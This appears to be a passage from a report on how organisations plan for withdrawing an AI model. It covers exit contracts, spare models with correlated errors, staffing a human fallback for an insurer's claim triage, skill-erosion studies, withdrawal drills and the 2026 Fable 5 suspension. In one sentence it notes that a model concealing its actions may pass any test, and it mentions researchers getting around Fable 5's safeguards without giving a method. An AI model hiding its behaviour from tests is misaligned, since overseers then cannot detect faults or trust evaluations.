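A contract can help with some of this. The notice period should be longer than the deployer's measured replacement time and should also cover changes in a model's version. Exit terms can require the developer to keep the old model available while the deployer moves, and let the deployer stop using it at once, without penalty, if it misbehaves. Data terms should let the deployer export its prompts, logs and training records in a usable form, and keep the logs long enough for an investigation. The supplier of a purchased product should have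 to name the model inside it and give warning before changing that model. None of these terms would prevent a government from ordering a suspension, as Fable 5's customers found in June 2026. The law requires some financial firms to have exit plans, but these terms are useful to any deployer.

### Models that nobody can retire

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. A deployer that keeps its own copy can continue using it even if the developer retires the model or the two have a dispute. But the deployer has to run, secure and monitor the model itself, and if the model misbehaves, the developer can't recall the copies or repair them remotely.

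The Republican chairs of two US House committees warned in a report of 20 November 2026 that American companies were widely adopting Chinese models and that removing them later would take years (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor.

The Pentagon's experience gives this forecast some support. Even with a direct order and a deadline, the department took seven months to remove one developer's models, and its contractors had trouble finding those models inside other companies' products. Removing models from a whole economy would involve thousands of companies, many of them unaware of which models their suppliers use. For example, a model inside a programming tool such as Cursor reaches every company that buys the tool.

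The chairs' estimate of "years" is probably too pessimistic for a single company. A company that knows where the model runs, has kept its tests and has not customised the model heavily is more likely to need something close to the insurer's 29 days than the Pentagon's seven months. The chairs also made their prediction in support of restrictions they favour, such as barring the models from federal contract work. Their estimate is more convincing as a measure of how long it would take to search through many suppliers than of how hard it is to replace Chinese models in particular.

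### Whether a second model would fail too

A spare model is useful only if it still works when the first one doesn't. The two may depend on the same supplier even if different developers made them. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large share of websites, disrupted ChatGPT and Claude at the same time. A deployer that treated OpenAI and Anthropic as independent sources would have lost access to both.

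Even a small shared dependency can cause most of the downtime that two models have in common. Suppose two models are each unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. They will be down together for less than an hour a year if their outages are unrelated, but for at least 17 hours if a fifth of each model's downtime comes from a supplier they share.

A government or developer that suspends a popular model for every customer can also overload the alternatives, because many customers will turn to the same few on the same day. If a deployer has an account with a second developer but no reserved capacity, its requests may fail or wait in a queue. The deployer can pay for reserved capacity, or keep a smaller model on its own machines for the most urgent cases.

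Shared faults in behaviour are harder to see than shared suppliers. Developers train on much of the same public text, sometimes use one model's output to train another, and aim for high scores on the same tests. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers differed. The study used exam-style questions and a job-applicant screening task, so the 60% figure may not hold for insurance claims. The findings still suggest that choosing the two best models on the market is not a reliable way to get models whose errors are independent.

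A model from the same family is an even weaker fallback if the fault came from training. Suppose the triage model treats badly written claims as less urgent because the people who rated its training examples preferred fluent ones. A smaller version trained on the same ratings will probably do the same, and so will last year's version if the developer used those ratings then. The insurer could restore service within an hour by switching to either, but urgent claims that are badly written would still end up in the wrong queue.

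The insurer can test whether the spare model shares the fault by running it on the claims that the first model got wrong, mixed with similar claims that it got right. If the spare fails on 40 of 50 claims that exposed the fault, it cannot serve as the fallback for this withdrawal, even if it comes from a very different developer. If it fails on two, the insurer has reasonable evidence that the fault is not shared. The test reveals little about undiscovered faults, and a model that conceals its actions may behave well in any test. Rules and people are safer fallbacks in those cases because they do not come from the same kind of training.

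### What several developers cost

Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on one model a mistake, regardless of any dispute with Anthropic. He had said in March that he wanted several developers on the same terms because he needed redundancy. He also argued that the best model changes from month to month, so a department with only one may end up with an inferior tool. A deployer that is able to leave also has a stronger position when it negotiates price and notice.

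But every extra model needs its own prompts, tests and security review, as well as staff who know its weaknesses. Each one must also be replaced when its developer retires it. If models last about a year before their developers announce retirement, a deployer with three of them may face a replacement every four months. A spare that nobody updates can become useless without anyone noticing, just as an unused contact centre can.

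Preparing a spare takes the insurer 44 days of work, the difference between the two columns of the earlier table, and much of that work recurs whenever the spare changes. To keep the spare in working order, the insurer could give it 5% of live claims, or 200 a day. Reviewing all 200 would occupy almost seven staff, so the insurer might review them fully only one day a month and run its test cases on the other days. With a spare ready, a replacement takes four days, which is within the limit for this service, instead of 29, which far exceeds it.

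That is worth paying for when a service has a short limit and its staff can't carry the full load, but it is hard to justify for a tool that summarises meetings, where a saved prompt and a few test cases are enough. For services in between, one well-maintained spare from a different developer is usually better than three neglected ones, and a third model adds little if it runs on the same cloud as the first two or has the same fault. When a planned retirement means the insurer has to replace a model anyway, it can time every step and use those figures instead of its guesses the next time it calculates how much work the fallback must carry.

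## Keeping enough people able to do the work

Until a replacement is ready, people have to do whatever work the rules and spare models can't. Firms often cite human oversight as their answer to AI failure, but Shelby argues that a fallback a firm has documented but not resourced "is not a control". A human fallback is real only if the firm has enough people who can still do the work without the model and who practise often enough to keep that ability. If a firm has closed its manual process or let it decay, Shelby calls the fallback fictional and treats the dependency as irreducible, whatever the firm has recorded in its register.

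A firm can meet one of these conditions and miss the others. The triage insurer's 60 trained staff might all be available when it switches off the model, but no longer remember how to assess a claim for a burst pipe. Or they might still have the skill but be too few to handle all the claims.

### How many people a withdrawal takes

In the busy season, the insurer receives 4,000 claims a day, and each trained person can triage 30. To keep the queue from exceeding 11,000 claims during a withdrawal of *R* days, it needs (4,000 − 11,000/*R*)/30 people, rounded up.

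| Length of withdrawal | Claims to triage each day | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 1,800 | 60 |
| 10 days | 2,900 | 97 |
| 19 days | about 3,420 | 115 |
| 220 days | 3,950 | 132 |
| No end date | 4,000 | 134 |

Customers lost Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026, and the Pentagon took roughly 220 days to stop using Claude. Over a 220-day disruption, the insurer can add an average of only 50 claims a day to the queue without exceeding the tolerable limit, so it needs almost as many people as if it had never had the model. Preparing for 19 days instead of 5 takes 55 more people, and extending that to 220 days takes only another 17.

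The table counts people at work on a given day. If one in ten is ill or on leave, the insurer needs 128 trained people to have 115 at work, and 147 to have 132. But busy-season volumes won't last for 220 days. In quieter weeks, when 3,000 claims arrive each day, 100 people can keep up.

The later extra people arrive, the more of them the insurer needs. If the 60 staff start at once but the extra people take four days to arrive, the queue will have reached 8,800, and the insurer will need 69 extra people instead of 55 to get through the remaining 15 days. If they arrive at the end of the fifth day, the queue will already be at its limit, and the insurer will need 134 people in total to stop it from growing.

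Fixed rules can reduce all these numbers. If rules sort 1,100 of the simplest claims each day, the insurer needs 78 people for a 19-day withdrawal and 95 for a 220-day one. It would then have to find 18 more people for the shorter withdrawal, which is far more realistic than finding 55.

### Checking what the model has already done

After stopping a faulty model, staff also have to find and correct its past mistakes. If the fault went unnoticed for ten days, the insurer has 40,000 suspect decisions to review. At 30 decisions per person per day, the review takes about 1,333 person-days, or about 22 working days for all 60 staff. The headcounts above don't include this work.

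If the insurer assigned 20 of the 60 people to the review, they would need 67 days, and the queue of new claims would reach its limit in just under four days instead of five. The insurer can save a lot of time by finding out where the errors are. If they all come from water-damage claims, of which 1,500 arrive each day, the review shrinks to 15,000 decisions and 500 person-days. The insurer should review open claims first, since a family may still be waiting in the wrong queue.

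Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, gives a name to what an AI system leaves behind after an organisation withdraws it. The paper sorts this debris into six kinds:

- Legitimacy debris is a lasting loss of public trust in the organisation.
- Accountability debris is responsibility for repairs that nobody has accepted.
- Capability debris is the loss of human skill and judgement.
- Data debris is wrong or biased classifications that remain in the records.
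- Procedural debris is a way of working that still assumes the system's output.
- Equity debris is harm that particular people continue to suffer from past decisions.

Data debris from the faulty model could easily mislead the insurer. When the model marks a claim as routine, the label stays on the file, and a claims handler who opens the file six weeks later may mistake the label for a colleague's judgement. If the insurer then uses those files to train or test the replacement, the new model may learn the old fault. Frimpong proposes a decommissioning protocol that first defines what triggers a withdrawal, then preserves the system's outputs, decision logs and data. The insurer needs these records to find the 40,000 decisions. It should also mark every label that came from the model, so that staff know which ones to distrust.

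An organisation should not assume that the people it assigns to correct an AI system's past errors will be free again when the replacement starts, because corrections can take years. Frimpong describes how the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The inquiry also condemned the authority's own conduct, so the algorithm was not the only cause. In 2021, government reports indicated that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

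The protocol is a proposal, and Frimpong doubts that many organisations would adopt it voluntarily, because they would have to document their own failures. The paper's other main example, a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned, is weaker evidence because, as Frimpong acknowledges, no verified account shows whether the tool affected Amazon's recruiters after it was withdrawn.

### Whether people can still do the work

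The closest documented case to this kind of withdrawal comes from accounting. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) examines a Finnish IT services firm with almost 1,000 employees. For over a decade, the firm had used specialised software to calculate the depreciation of its clients' assets and fill in the tax forms. In 2015 it moved to a general accounting system that left most of this work to people.

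The accountants were still there, but they didn't know how to do parts of the job. One had learned the work by hand and forgotten much of it, while another had started after the software arrived and never learned it. They couldn't tell the firm which features to ask for in the new system because they hadn't known everything the old one did. It took them months to discover that the balance sheet didn't add up. The old software had allocated certain depreciation differences automatically, and nobody had done it since.

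The staff recovered by studying the regulations, copying the old software's tax form into a spreadsheet and writing manuals together. The firm also sent them on courses and bought advice from the company that had made the software. An organisation that withdraws a misbehaving model would struggle to do the same, because the model's old outputs may be wrong and the developer may not understand the fault. It would do better to keep a few hundred cases that people decided before it adopted the model, along with the reasons for each decision.

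Rinta-Kahila and colleagues interviewed 16 people, but only three had worked with both systems, and the old software followed programmed rules rather than learning from data. The study therefore can't show how common such losses are, but it does show how a firm can miss them. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a longer paper apparently about the same firm, explains that people who rely on automation become complacent, pay less attention to what it does and stop maintaining their own skills. Staff and managers may not notice the loss of skill while the automation works. The paper also cites aviation research linking crashes to pilots who had relied on cockpit automation and could not respond properly when it failed.

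#### Doctors who use AI to find polyps

Medicine offers better measurements, but the results conflict. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that began using AI to spot polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The 19 doctors studied had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a precancerous polyp, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The drop was six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

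The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or avoid it, so something else may have changed between them. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study almost doubled. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex. However, doctors using AI in the second period found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, also below the original rate. The doctors may have lost skill that the AI only partly made up for, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

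A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the difference was not significant after the researchers allowed for variation between doctors.

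Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they did the unaided examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. People may try less hard when they are used to having help, and recover once it is gone. That would be encouraging for withdrawals, because the Norwegian design resembles one more closely. But the trial was too small to rule out a modest loss, and some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase.

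Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. In long studies, however, doctors may improve with experience, which can hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of declining skill in only one study, the Polish one.

Neither trial provides much evidence about a model that has taken over a task completely. The doctors still guided the instrument and looked at the screen themselves, with the AI checking it too. The insurer's staff are more like the Finnish accountants, because the model triages every claim and they may go months without triaging any.

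#### People who use language models

Short experiments show that people can perform worse unaided after only minutes of using AI. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants a chatbot for 12 fraction problems and then removed it without warning. These participants solved 57% of the next three problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. The way the researchers excluded weaker participants probably exaggerated the gap. In a second experiment that fixed this, the chatbot group solved 71% and the other group 77%.

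In the second experiment, participants who mainly asked the chatbot for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the people who had worked alone. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They were also online volunteers whose pay did not depend on their answers, and people are unlikely to forget fractions in 15 minutes, so the results are better evidence of reduced effort than of lost skill. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a different experiment in which people did no worse immediately after losing AI, and less educated participants did slightly better than those who had never had it.

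The evidence from working life is thinner. *Brainrot* (2026) summarises a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers, in which those who had AI help were worse at understanding, reading and debugging code. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes an analysis of Italian programmers' activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code, after Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023. The analysis found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of their output, though the less experienced programmers improved. Programmers probably depended on such tools much less then, and the analysis covered only a short period.

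*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, who were asked to work for four days without language models. Many underestimated how long their tasks would take. Some accepted lower quality, and others put work off until they could use the models again. One junior developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Ten people can't represent a workforce, but a manager should still be wary of relying on staff's own estimates of how quickly they could work without the model. Postponing work also wouldn't help an insurer whose queue is growing by 2,200 claims a day.

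#### Measuring what staff can do

Since the studies disagree, the insurer has to test its own staff working without the model. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people solving logic puzzles did better with AI than they then did alone. The insurer could give each person 30 old claims with known answers every three months and record the errors and the time taken. Testing all 60 staff would take 60 person-days each time, or 240 a year, roughly the work of one full-time employee.

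Speed matters as well as accuracy. If people who are out of practice manage 25 claims a day instead of 30, the 60 staff can hold out for 4.4 days instead of 5, and a 19-day withdrawal needs 137 people instead of 115. The tests should include unusual claims, because people are likely to forget rare tasks first. The insurer should also list everything the model does, including steps that nobody sees. For example, if the model checks for duplicate claims while it sorts them, staff who only sort will let the duplicates through.

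### Ways to keep people ready

If no rules handle the simplest claims, the insurer is 55 people short for a 19-day withdrawal. It can fill the gap in several ways, and the costs below assume that an employee costs £40,000 a year and takes five days to learn triage.

| Option | When it helps | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 55 reserve staff with no other work | At once | £2.2 million a year |
| 55 reserve staff with other jobs | Within a day or so | 275 person-days of training, plus their usual work during a withdrawal |
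| Rotation through manual work | Before a withdrawal | Little, if it uses the daily review |
| Scheduled days without AI | Before a withdrawal | A queue of up to 2,200 claims each time |
| Former staff | After several days | Small until called, then wages |
| Outside contractors | After about ten days | A standing fee, then a high daily rate |
| Urgent claims only | At once | Longer waits for everyone else |

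Reserve staff with other jobs are the obvious choice, since the insurer's 60 triage staff already have other jobs. No other plan can rely on the same people, and they should come from departments that don't use the same developer's models, so that they won't have extra work of their own if those models are shut down or replaced.

Rotation keeps these people in practice, and the insurer may already be paying for the work it requires. To detect faults, almost seven people a day triage a sample of 200 claims without seeing the model's answers, as they would in a withdrawal. If 115 people share this task, each gets a turn about every 17 days. Nobody has shown that this is often enough, but the insurer could use the triage records to see whose speed or accuracy was slipping. A random sample will contain few unusual claims, so the insurer should add some.

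A scheduled day without AI lets the whole department practise together, including the handovers between teams. A quiet day is better, because a busy one would leave 2,200 claims waiting, and the model would take almost three days to clear them. Such days may not be enough on their own to maintain people's skills. In the Polish study, the centres switched the AI off on randomly chosen dates and doctors did nearly half of the later examinations without it, yet their unaided detection rate still appeared to fall.

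Former staff know the work, but they may have found other jobs or not want to come back. If they need four days to start and only half agree to return, the insurer must list 138 people to get the 69 it needs. Someone who left three years ago will also have to learn the new policies and computer systems, and will need a working password on the first morning.

Contractors can supply more people, but if they take ten days to start and the 60 staff work alone until then, the queue will reach 22,000, twice the limit. If rules sort the simplest claims, the queue will only just reach the limit on day ten, and 37 contractors can then hold it there for as long as necessary. The contract should require the supplier to work without the withdrawn model, which its staff may well use. It should also reserve the people, because the supplier's other clients may lose the same model on the same day.

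The insurer needs only 14 people to triage all 400 urgent claims that arrive each day. Limiting the service to those claims protects the families in most danger during the first hours, while other staff find their instructions and log in. The other 3,600 daily claims would wait, and their queue would reach 11,000 in about three days. Prioritizing urgent claims therefore does not give the insurer a longer disruption limit, because the other customers can't wait indefinitely.

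The cheapest sensible plan combines several of these. Rules reduce the number of people needed for the first 19 days to 78, so the insurer trains 18 more employees, which takes 90 person-days, and rotates all 78 through the daily review. With those 78 working, the queue will grow to about 10,640 by the end of day 19, which is almost the limit. Contracting 19 more people from that point covers a withdrawal of 220 days, provided the 78 can stay away from their usual jobs that long. If they can't, the insurer needs a larger contract.

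### Whether spare capacity cancels the savings

Firms adopt AI to employ fewer people, which is the obvious objection to keeping staff in reserve. The insurer's model does the work of 134 people, which at £40,000 each saves about £5.4 million a year before the cost of the model. If the insurer paid 115 people to be available in case the model was withdrawn, it would lose 86% of that saving. The accounting manager at the Finnish firm told Rinta-Kahila and colleagues that profit margins in the business were so thin that automation was "the way to go". The researchers were unsure how much the accountants' recovered skills were worth if the firm was going to automate more work anyway.

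The objection holds for idle staff but is much weaker for people who have other jobs. Training 18 extra employees takes 90 person-days in total and costs the insurer roughly £16,000, and the daily review that keeps them in practice already serves another purpose. The larger cost arises only during a withdrawal, when 78 people leave their usual work. Most services don't need even this much. In the 2026 survey, UK firms rated only about 7% of their AI systems as highly material, and some of those will have a spare model or a set of rules that can do most of the work.

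Skilled people are also useful while the model is running. Losing the software frustrated the Finnish accounting manager, but he also saw a benefit in having staff who could tell when a number made no sense. Somebody who can triage a claim by hand can recognise a bad decision by the model, so faults may be noticed sooner. Finding the fault one day sooner would mean 4,000 fewer suspect decisions and save the insurer 133 person-days of review, which is more than it spends on training the 18 extra people.

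The objection becomes much stronger as a firm automates more of its work. The cheap reserve depends on having 78 suitable people in other jobs, and an insurer that has also automated its call centre, complaints and accounts may not have them. It would then have to pay for idle staff, rely on contractors, or accept that triage stops when the model does. The insurer should count its possible reserves across the whole company before approving each round of job cuts, because a department that seems unrelated to triage may employ the people who would keep triage running.

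## Testing a withdrawal before it is needed

The triage insurer plans to cover a 19-day withdrawal with 78 people and a set of fixed rules. If each person triages 30 claims a day, the plan leaves the queue just 360 claims below its limit. If they manage only 27, the queue reaches the limit on day 14. The insurer can't tell which figure is right until people do the work, and it is much better to find out before the model has to be withdrawn.

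### What makes a scenario severe but plausible

UK rules require financial firms to test regularly whether they can stay within their impact tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. The regulators deliberately did not define "severe but plausible" in detail. The PRA suggests that firms look at past incidents and near misses, including those in other sectors and countries. A firm can then make a scenario more severe by removing more resources or removing them for longer. Severity has a limit, because the PRA accepts that some firms could not stay within tolerance if they lost power, transport or telecommunications.

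The Investment Association's *Operational Resilience* (2024), a guide that the trade body for UK investment managers wrote with 14 member firms, warns against confusing plausibility with probability. An event can be plausible even if it is improbable, so an insurer can't rule out losing its model just because the developer has never withdrawn one.

The guide's scenario library gives each scenario a short and a long duration. These range from 12 to 48 hours for the loss of a technology provider, and from 24 hours to two weeks for a cyber-attack on a supplier. The firms thought anything longer might begin to seem implausible. Two years later, customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Since the PRA tells firms to learn from past incidents, a three-week suspension now counts as plausible, and a firm that tests only a 48-hour loss of its model is probably not testing a severe disruption.

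A written scenario should state what has been withdrawn, what still works, when the loss begins and how much notice anyone had. The organiser also decides how long the loss will last but doesn't tell the participants, because they wouldn't know this in a real withdrawal. The insurer's scenario might begin at 4 p.m. on a Friday in January, when the developer disables the triage model without notice. The other models keep working, 2,000 claims are already waiting after a storm, and the head of claims is on a plane.

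The scenario also needs a cause for the withdrawal. A firm ignores the cause when it sets a tolerance, but in a test the cause determines which fallbacks are allowed. For instance, a dispute with the developer rules out all its models, and a fault from training makes related models suspect. Participants should accept the cause without arguing over whether it could happen, because the PRA wants these tests to concentrate on response and recovery.

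### Five scenarios for an AI model

| Scenario | Duration | What is lost | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | 6 hours | All of one developer's models | Whether anyone notices, and whether requests survive |
| Suspension | 21 days | One model, without notice | Whether the fallback can last |
| Loss of a model family | Permanent | The model, its earlier versions and its close relatives | Whether a replacement arrives in time |
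| Loss of several providers | 3 days | The main model and the spare | Whether the service can run without AI |
| Untrustworthy outputs | 10 days unnoticed, then a withdrawal | Nothing, at first | Whether the checks find the fault |

In the busy season, about 1,000 claims reach the insurer in six hours. The restored model can clear them in a little over a day without help, so the insurer can wait. It mostly needs to check that claims sent during the outage were queued and not lost. A bank that must settle payments by the end of the day has much less time to recover.

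The 21-day suspension is only two days longer than the insurer planned for, but without a spare model, the insurer's 78 people and the rules reach the limit during day 20. The insurer needs either two more trained people from the start or contractors working by day 20. The organiser should run this scenario once with the spare model working and once without it, because a spare that takes over after four days makes the rest of the plan look better than it is.

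If the model is never restored and related models have the same fault, an insurer with no spare needs 29 days to install a replacement, and contractors would have to cover at least the last nine. The discussion should also extend well beyond day 29, because the Pentagon took seven months to replace Claude, and someone has to do the 78 people's usual jobs in the meantime.

The three-day loss of several providers is at the upper end of the library's range for losing more than one technology. If people and rules are still working, the queue grows by only 1,680 claims. If the rules run on the same cloud as the models, it grows by 4,980. If the staff's login system is also on that cloud, nobody can work, and the insurer passes its limit of 11,000 before the third day ends. A small change in which systems the scenario removes can therefore determine whether the insurer stays well within its limit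 or breaches it.

The last scenario follows from the PRA's expectation that firms test recovery from a loss of integrity as well as availability. The insurer's reviewers already triage 200 claims a day without seeing the model's answers. The organiser can alter the copies of those answers used for comparison so that 4% contain a harmful error, while customers still get the original answers. If the reviewers are doing the checks properly, they have an 81% chance of raising the alarm on the first day and only about a 4% chance of going two days without raising it. If two days do pass without an alarm, the organiser should find out whether anybody is doing the checks properly.

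### What each kind of test can show

The cheapest test is a discussion around a table. An organiser reads out the scenario in stages, and the people who would be in charge explain what they would do. In half a day they may discover that two departments plan to borrow the same 20 people, or that the only manager who can order a stop has no deputy. But their estimates of how long things would take are all guesses, as the managing agents' forecasts were in the Lloyd's exercise.

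In a simulation, people do the work on a copy of the system. For example, twenty of the insurer's staff could spend half a day triaging 300 old claims with the model turned off. This measures their speed, and also their errors, because the right answers are already known. It will also reveal expired passwords and missing instructions. It can't reproduce a queue of thousands of claims or the phone calls from people waiting for a decision.

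The insurer can also run the fallback alongside the model, so that both handle the same live claims but only the model's answers take effect. The daily review does this on a small scale, with people as the fallback. A spare model could process all 4,000 claims, which would show whether it copes with full volume and where it disagrees with the main model. However, running both in parallel doesn't test the handover, and people may take less care over answers that nobody will use.

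Switching the model off in live service is the only test that covers everything together, including other software that depends on the model's output. A surveyor's booking system, for instance, might wait indefinitely for a label that only the model supplied. The PRA expects firms to consider the entire chain of activities behind a service when they plan tests, and switching the model off live is the surest way to cover that chain.

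A live test is also the only kind that can harm customers. The PRA warns that testing should not pose a material risk of disruption, and it expects firms to assess that risk before a live test. The insurer could begin by withdrawing the model from a tenth of its claims when the queue is short, and turn it back on if 3,000 claims are waiting. Once it has more confidence, it could withdraw the model for a full day in the busy season. That should leave a backlog of 560 claims, which the model can clear in less than a day. The insurer should never test the untrustworthy-output scenario live, because that would mean deliberately giving real customers wrong answers.

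Evidence from bank cybersecurity supports testing withdrawals on working systems. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* reports that UK regulators require simulated attacks on banks' actual systems, while American regulators concentrate on tabletop exercises. The UK tests concerned security rather than fallbacks, but in 2025 they still found gaps in basic defences that a bank might well have missed if it had only discussed its defences.

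The PRA also expects firms that change their operations more often to test more often. AI models change frequently, so it is sensible to repeat the parallel run with every new version and to hold a live test at least once a year for services with short limits. Suppliers have to take part in testing models inside purchased products. The PRA expects contracts for material outsourcing to require both sides to test their contingency plans. A supplier that has never run its product without the model can't give the insurer much assurance.

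### What to record, and what counts as failure

Suppose the insurer combines the untrustworthy-output scenario with a 21-day withdrawal, assumes that the spare model has the same fault, and gets these results:

| Measure | Planned | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice the fault | 24 hours | 26 hours |
| Time to decide | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Time to stop the model | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Time from stopping the model to starting the fallback | Immediate | 18 hours |
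| Claims triaged per person per day | 30 | 27 |
| Harmful errors by staff | 1% | 1.7% |
| Time until the backlog reaches its limit | 19.6 days | 10.8 days |

The first three rows give the length of the exposure. In 31 hours, the faulty model would make about 155 extra harmful errors, close to the 145 the insurer had planned for. The damage comes from the late start and the slower staff, shown in the next two rows. During the 18 hours before anyone starts, 3,000 claims pile up, and after that the staff fall behind by 794 claims a day instead of 560. Together, these results nearly halve the time the insurer can last, though neither looks disastrous by itself.

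The insurer can measure the delay and the speed in a day or two and project them over the full 21-day scenario, but it needs enough cases to measure errors. Five harmful errors in 300 claims is a rate of 1.7%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 4%, so this result doesn't establish that staff are within the 2.5% correctness threshold.

The insurer should write down what counts as failure before the test, when nobody has a result to defend. The plan has failed if:

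- the projected backlog passes the tolerable limit before the scenario ends
- the fallback's error rate is above the correctness threshold, even if it handles every claim on time
- a single serious event occurs, such as disclosing a customer's medical records
- the fallback turns out to need the model that the insurer has withdrawn.

The insurer has failed its own test on the first of these by about ten days. A test is inconclusive if nobody recorded the volume or the errors, and the insurer has to repeat it.

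The rules require firms to stay within tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios, which gives firms a reason to avoid finding failures. Yet the regulators also want them to keep raising the severity until they find their limits. The Investment Association's working group worried about this tension and suggested a baseline scenario with extra "stress factors" that the organiser adds during the test. The insurer has to improve its plan if it fails the baseline. If it fails only after the organiser has also removed the spare model, the contractors and a fifth of the staff, it has learned where its limit lies. The PRA then leaves the board to judge whether that limit is acceptable and to explain its reasoning to supervisors.

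### How well firms test now

The FCA's March 2026 review found that some firms claimed in their self-assessments that they could recover from any scenario, but gave no evidence of having tested this with sufficiently severe scenarios. According to Covington, the regulator questioned whether the boards that approved those documents had enough assurance to approve them. The claim is hard to believe in any case, because the organiser of a test can always make the disruption longer. The FCA recognises that many firms would find it a complex challenge to stay within tolerance after a severe cyber-attack or a significant outage at a supplier.

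HFW reports that the better firms tested scenarios that would breach their tolerances, documented recovery times and workarounds, and assessed how far they could trust the results. Some had tested jointly with their suppliers.

Regulation Tomorrow notes that some firms also gave little evidence of testing their communications during exercises, or of planning for the loss of their usual channels. Such gaps could easily cause problems for a deployer whose customers normally ask questions through an AI assistant. If the assistant runs on the withdrawn model, the deployer loses its main way of telling customers about the withdrawal.

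The Investment Association's guide records earlier FCA feedback that some firms' scenarios were not severe enough and that firms should not rely only on tests of individual components. The association also compared its members' practices and found that they disagreed about what "severe but plausible" meant. Testing may be worse outside finance, since few respondents to ISACA's poll knew of a regularly tested process for stopping AI. None of this evidence measures how often a fallback works when a firm needs it.

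UK authorities also organise exercises for the whole financial sector. SIMEX 24 simulated an infrastructure failure so serious that the sector would have to shut down completely and restart, according to FF News' *SIMEX 24*. An exercise like this can test how well firms and authorities coordinate, which no single firm can test alone. But after an infrastructure failure, a firm can normally restart the same software and trust it as before, whereas it can't trust a model that has misbehaved.

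There is no known published exercise in which an organisation removed an AI model from a working service, though firms may well have run some privately. The nearest published work is the small South Korean study of people working without language models, which examined individuals' experience rather than a service's performance. In place of such an exercise, the best evidence about organisations comes from real withdrawals.

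### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that only a few trusted security partners could use. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June (10:21 p.m. in London), the company received an export control order that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for every customer.

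Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it could comply only by blocking everyone's access to Fable 5. All its other models stayed available.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, numbering more than 100 companies and agencies according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July and to the large cloud platforms later, so customers who used it through those platforms waited longer than the 19 days suggested by headlines.

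#### What users did

Companies that offered a choice of models reacted quickly. GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from Copilot, its programming assistant, on the day of the order and left three other Claude models in place. On 14 June, more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the administration to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a security adviser and former White House official, told the outlet that the halt would cut short a period of experimentation.

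Reliable news was scarce. One website reported that developers had regained access to Fable 5, then retracted the story because the model was still suspended on 22 June (Tech Jack Solutions' *[Withdrawn] Earlier Report That the Fable 5 API Had Been Restored* (2026)). An organiser can put a similar false report into a scenario to see whether anyone sends the reserve staff home before checking it.

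#### The warning about automatic fallback

Three days after the order, the advisory firm Gartner told customers not to rely on Anthropic's automatic fallback to its other models. Its paper *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (Mesaglio, D'Hoinne and colleagues, 2026) advised companies to decide for each use whether an approved alternative was good enough, and to pause any work that could not tolerate lower quality, different safety behaviour or a different way of using tools. Work that required the most capable model might have to go back to people.

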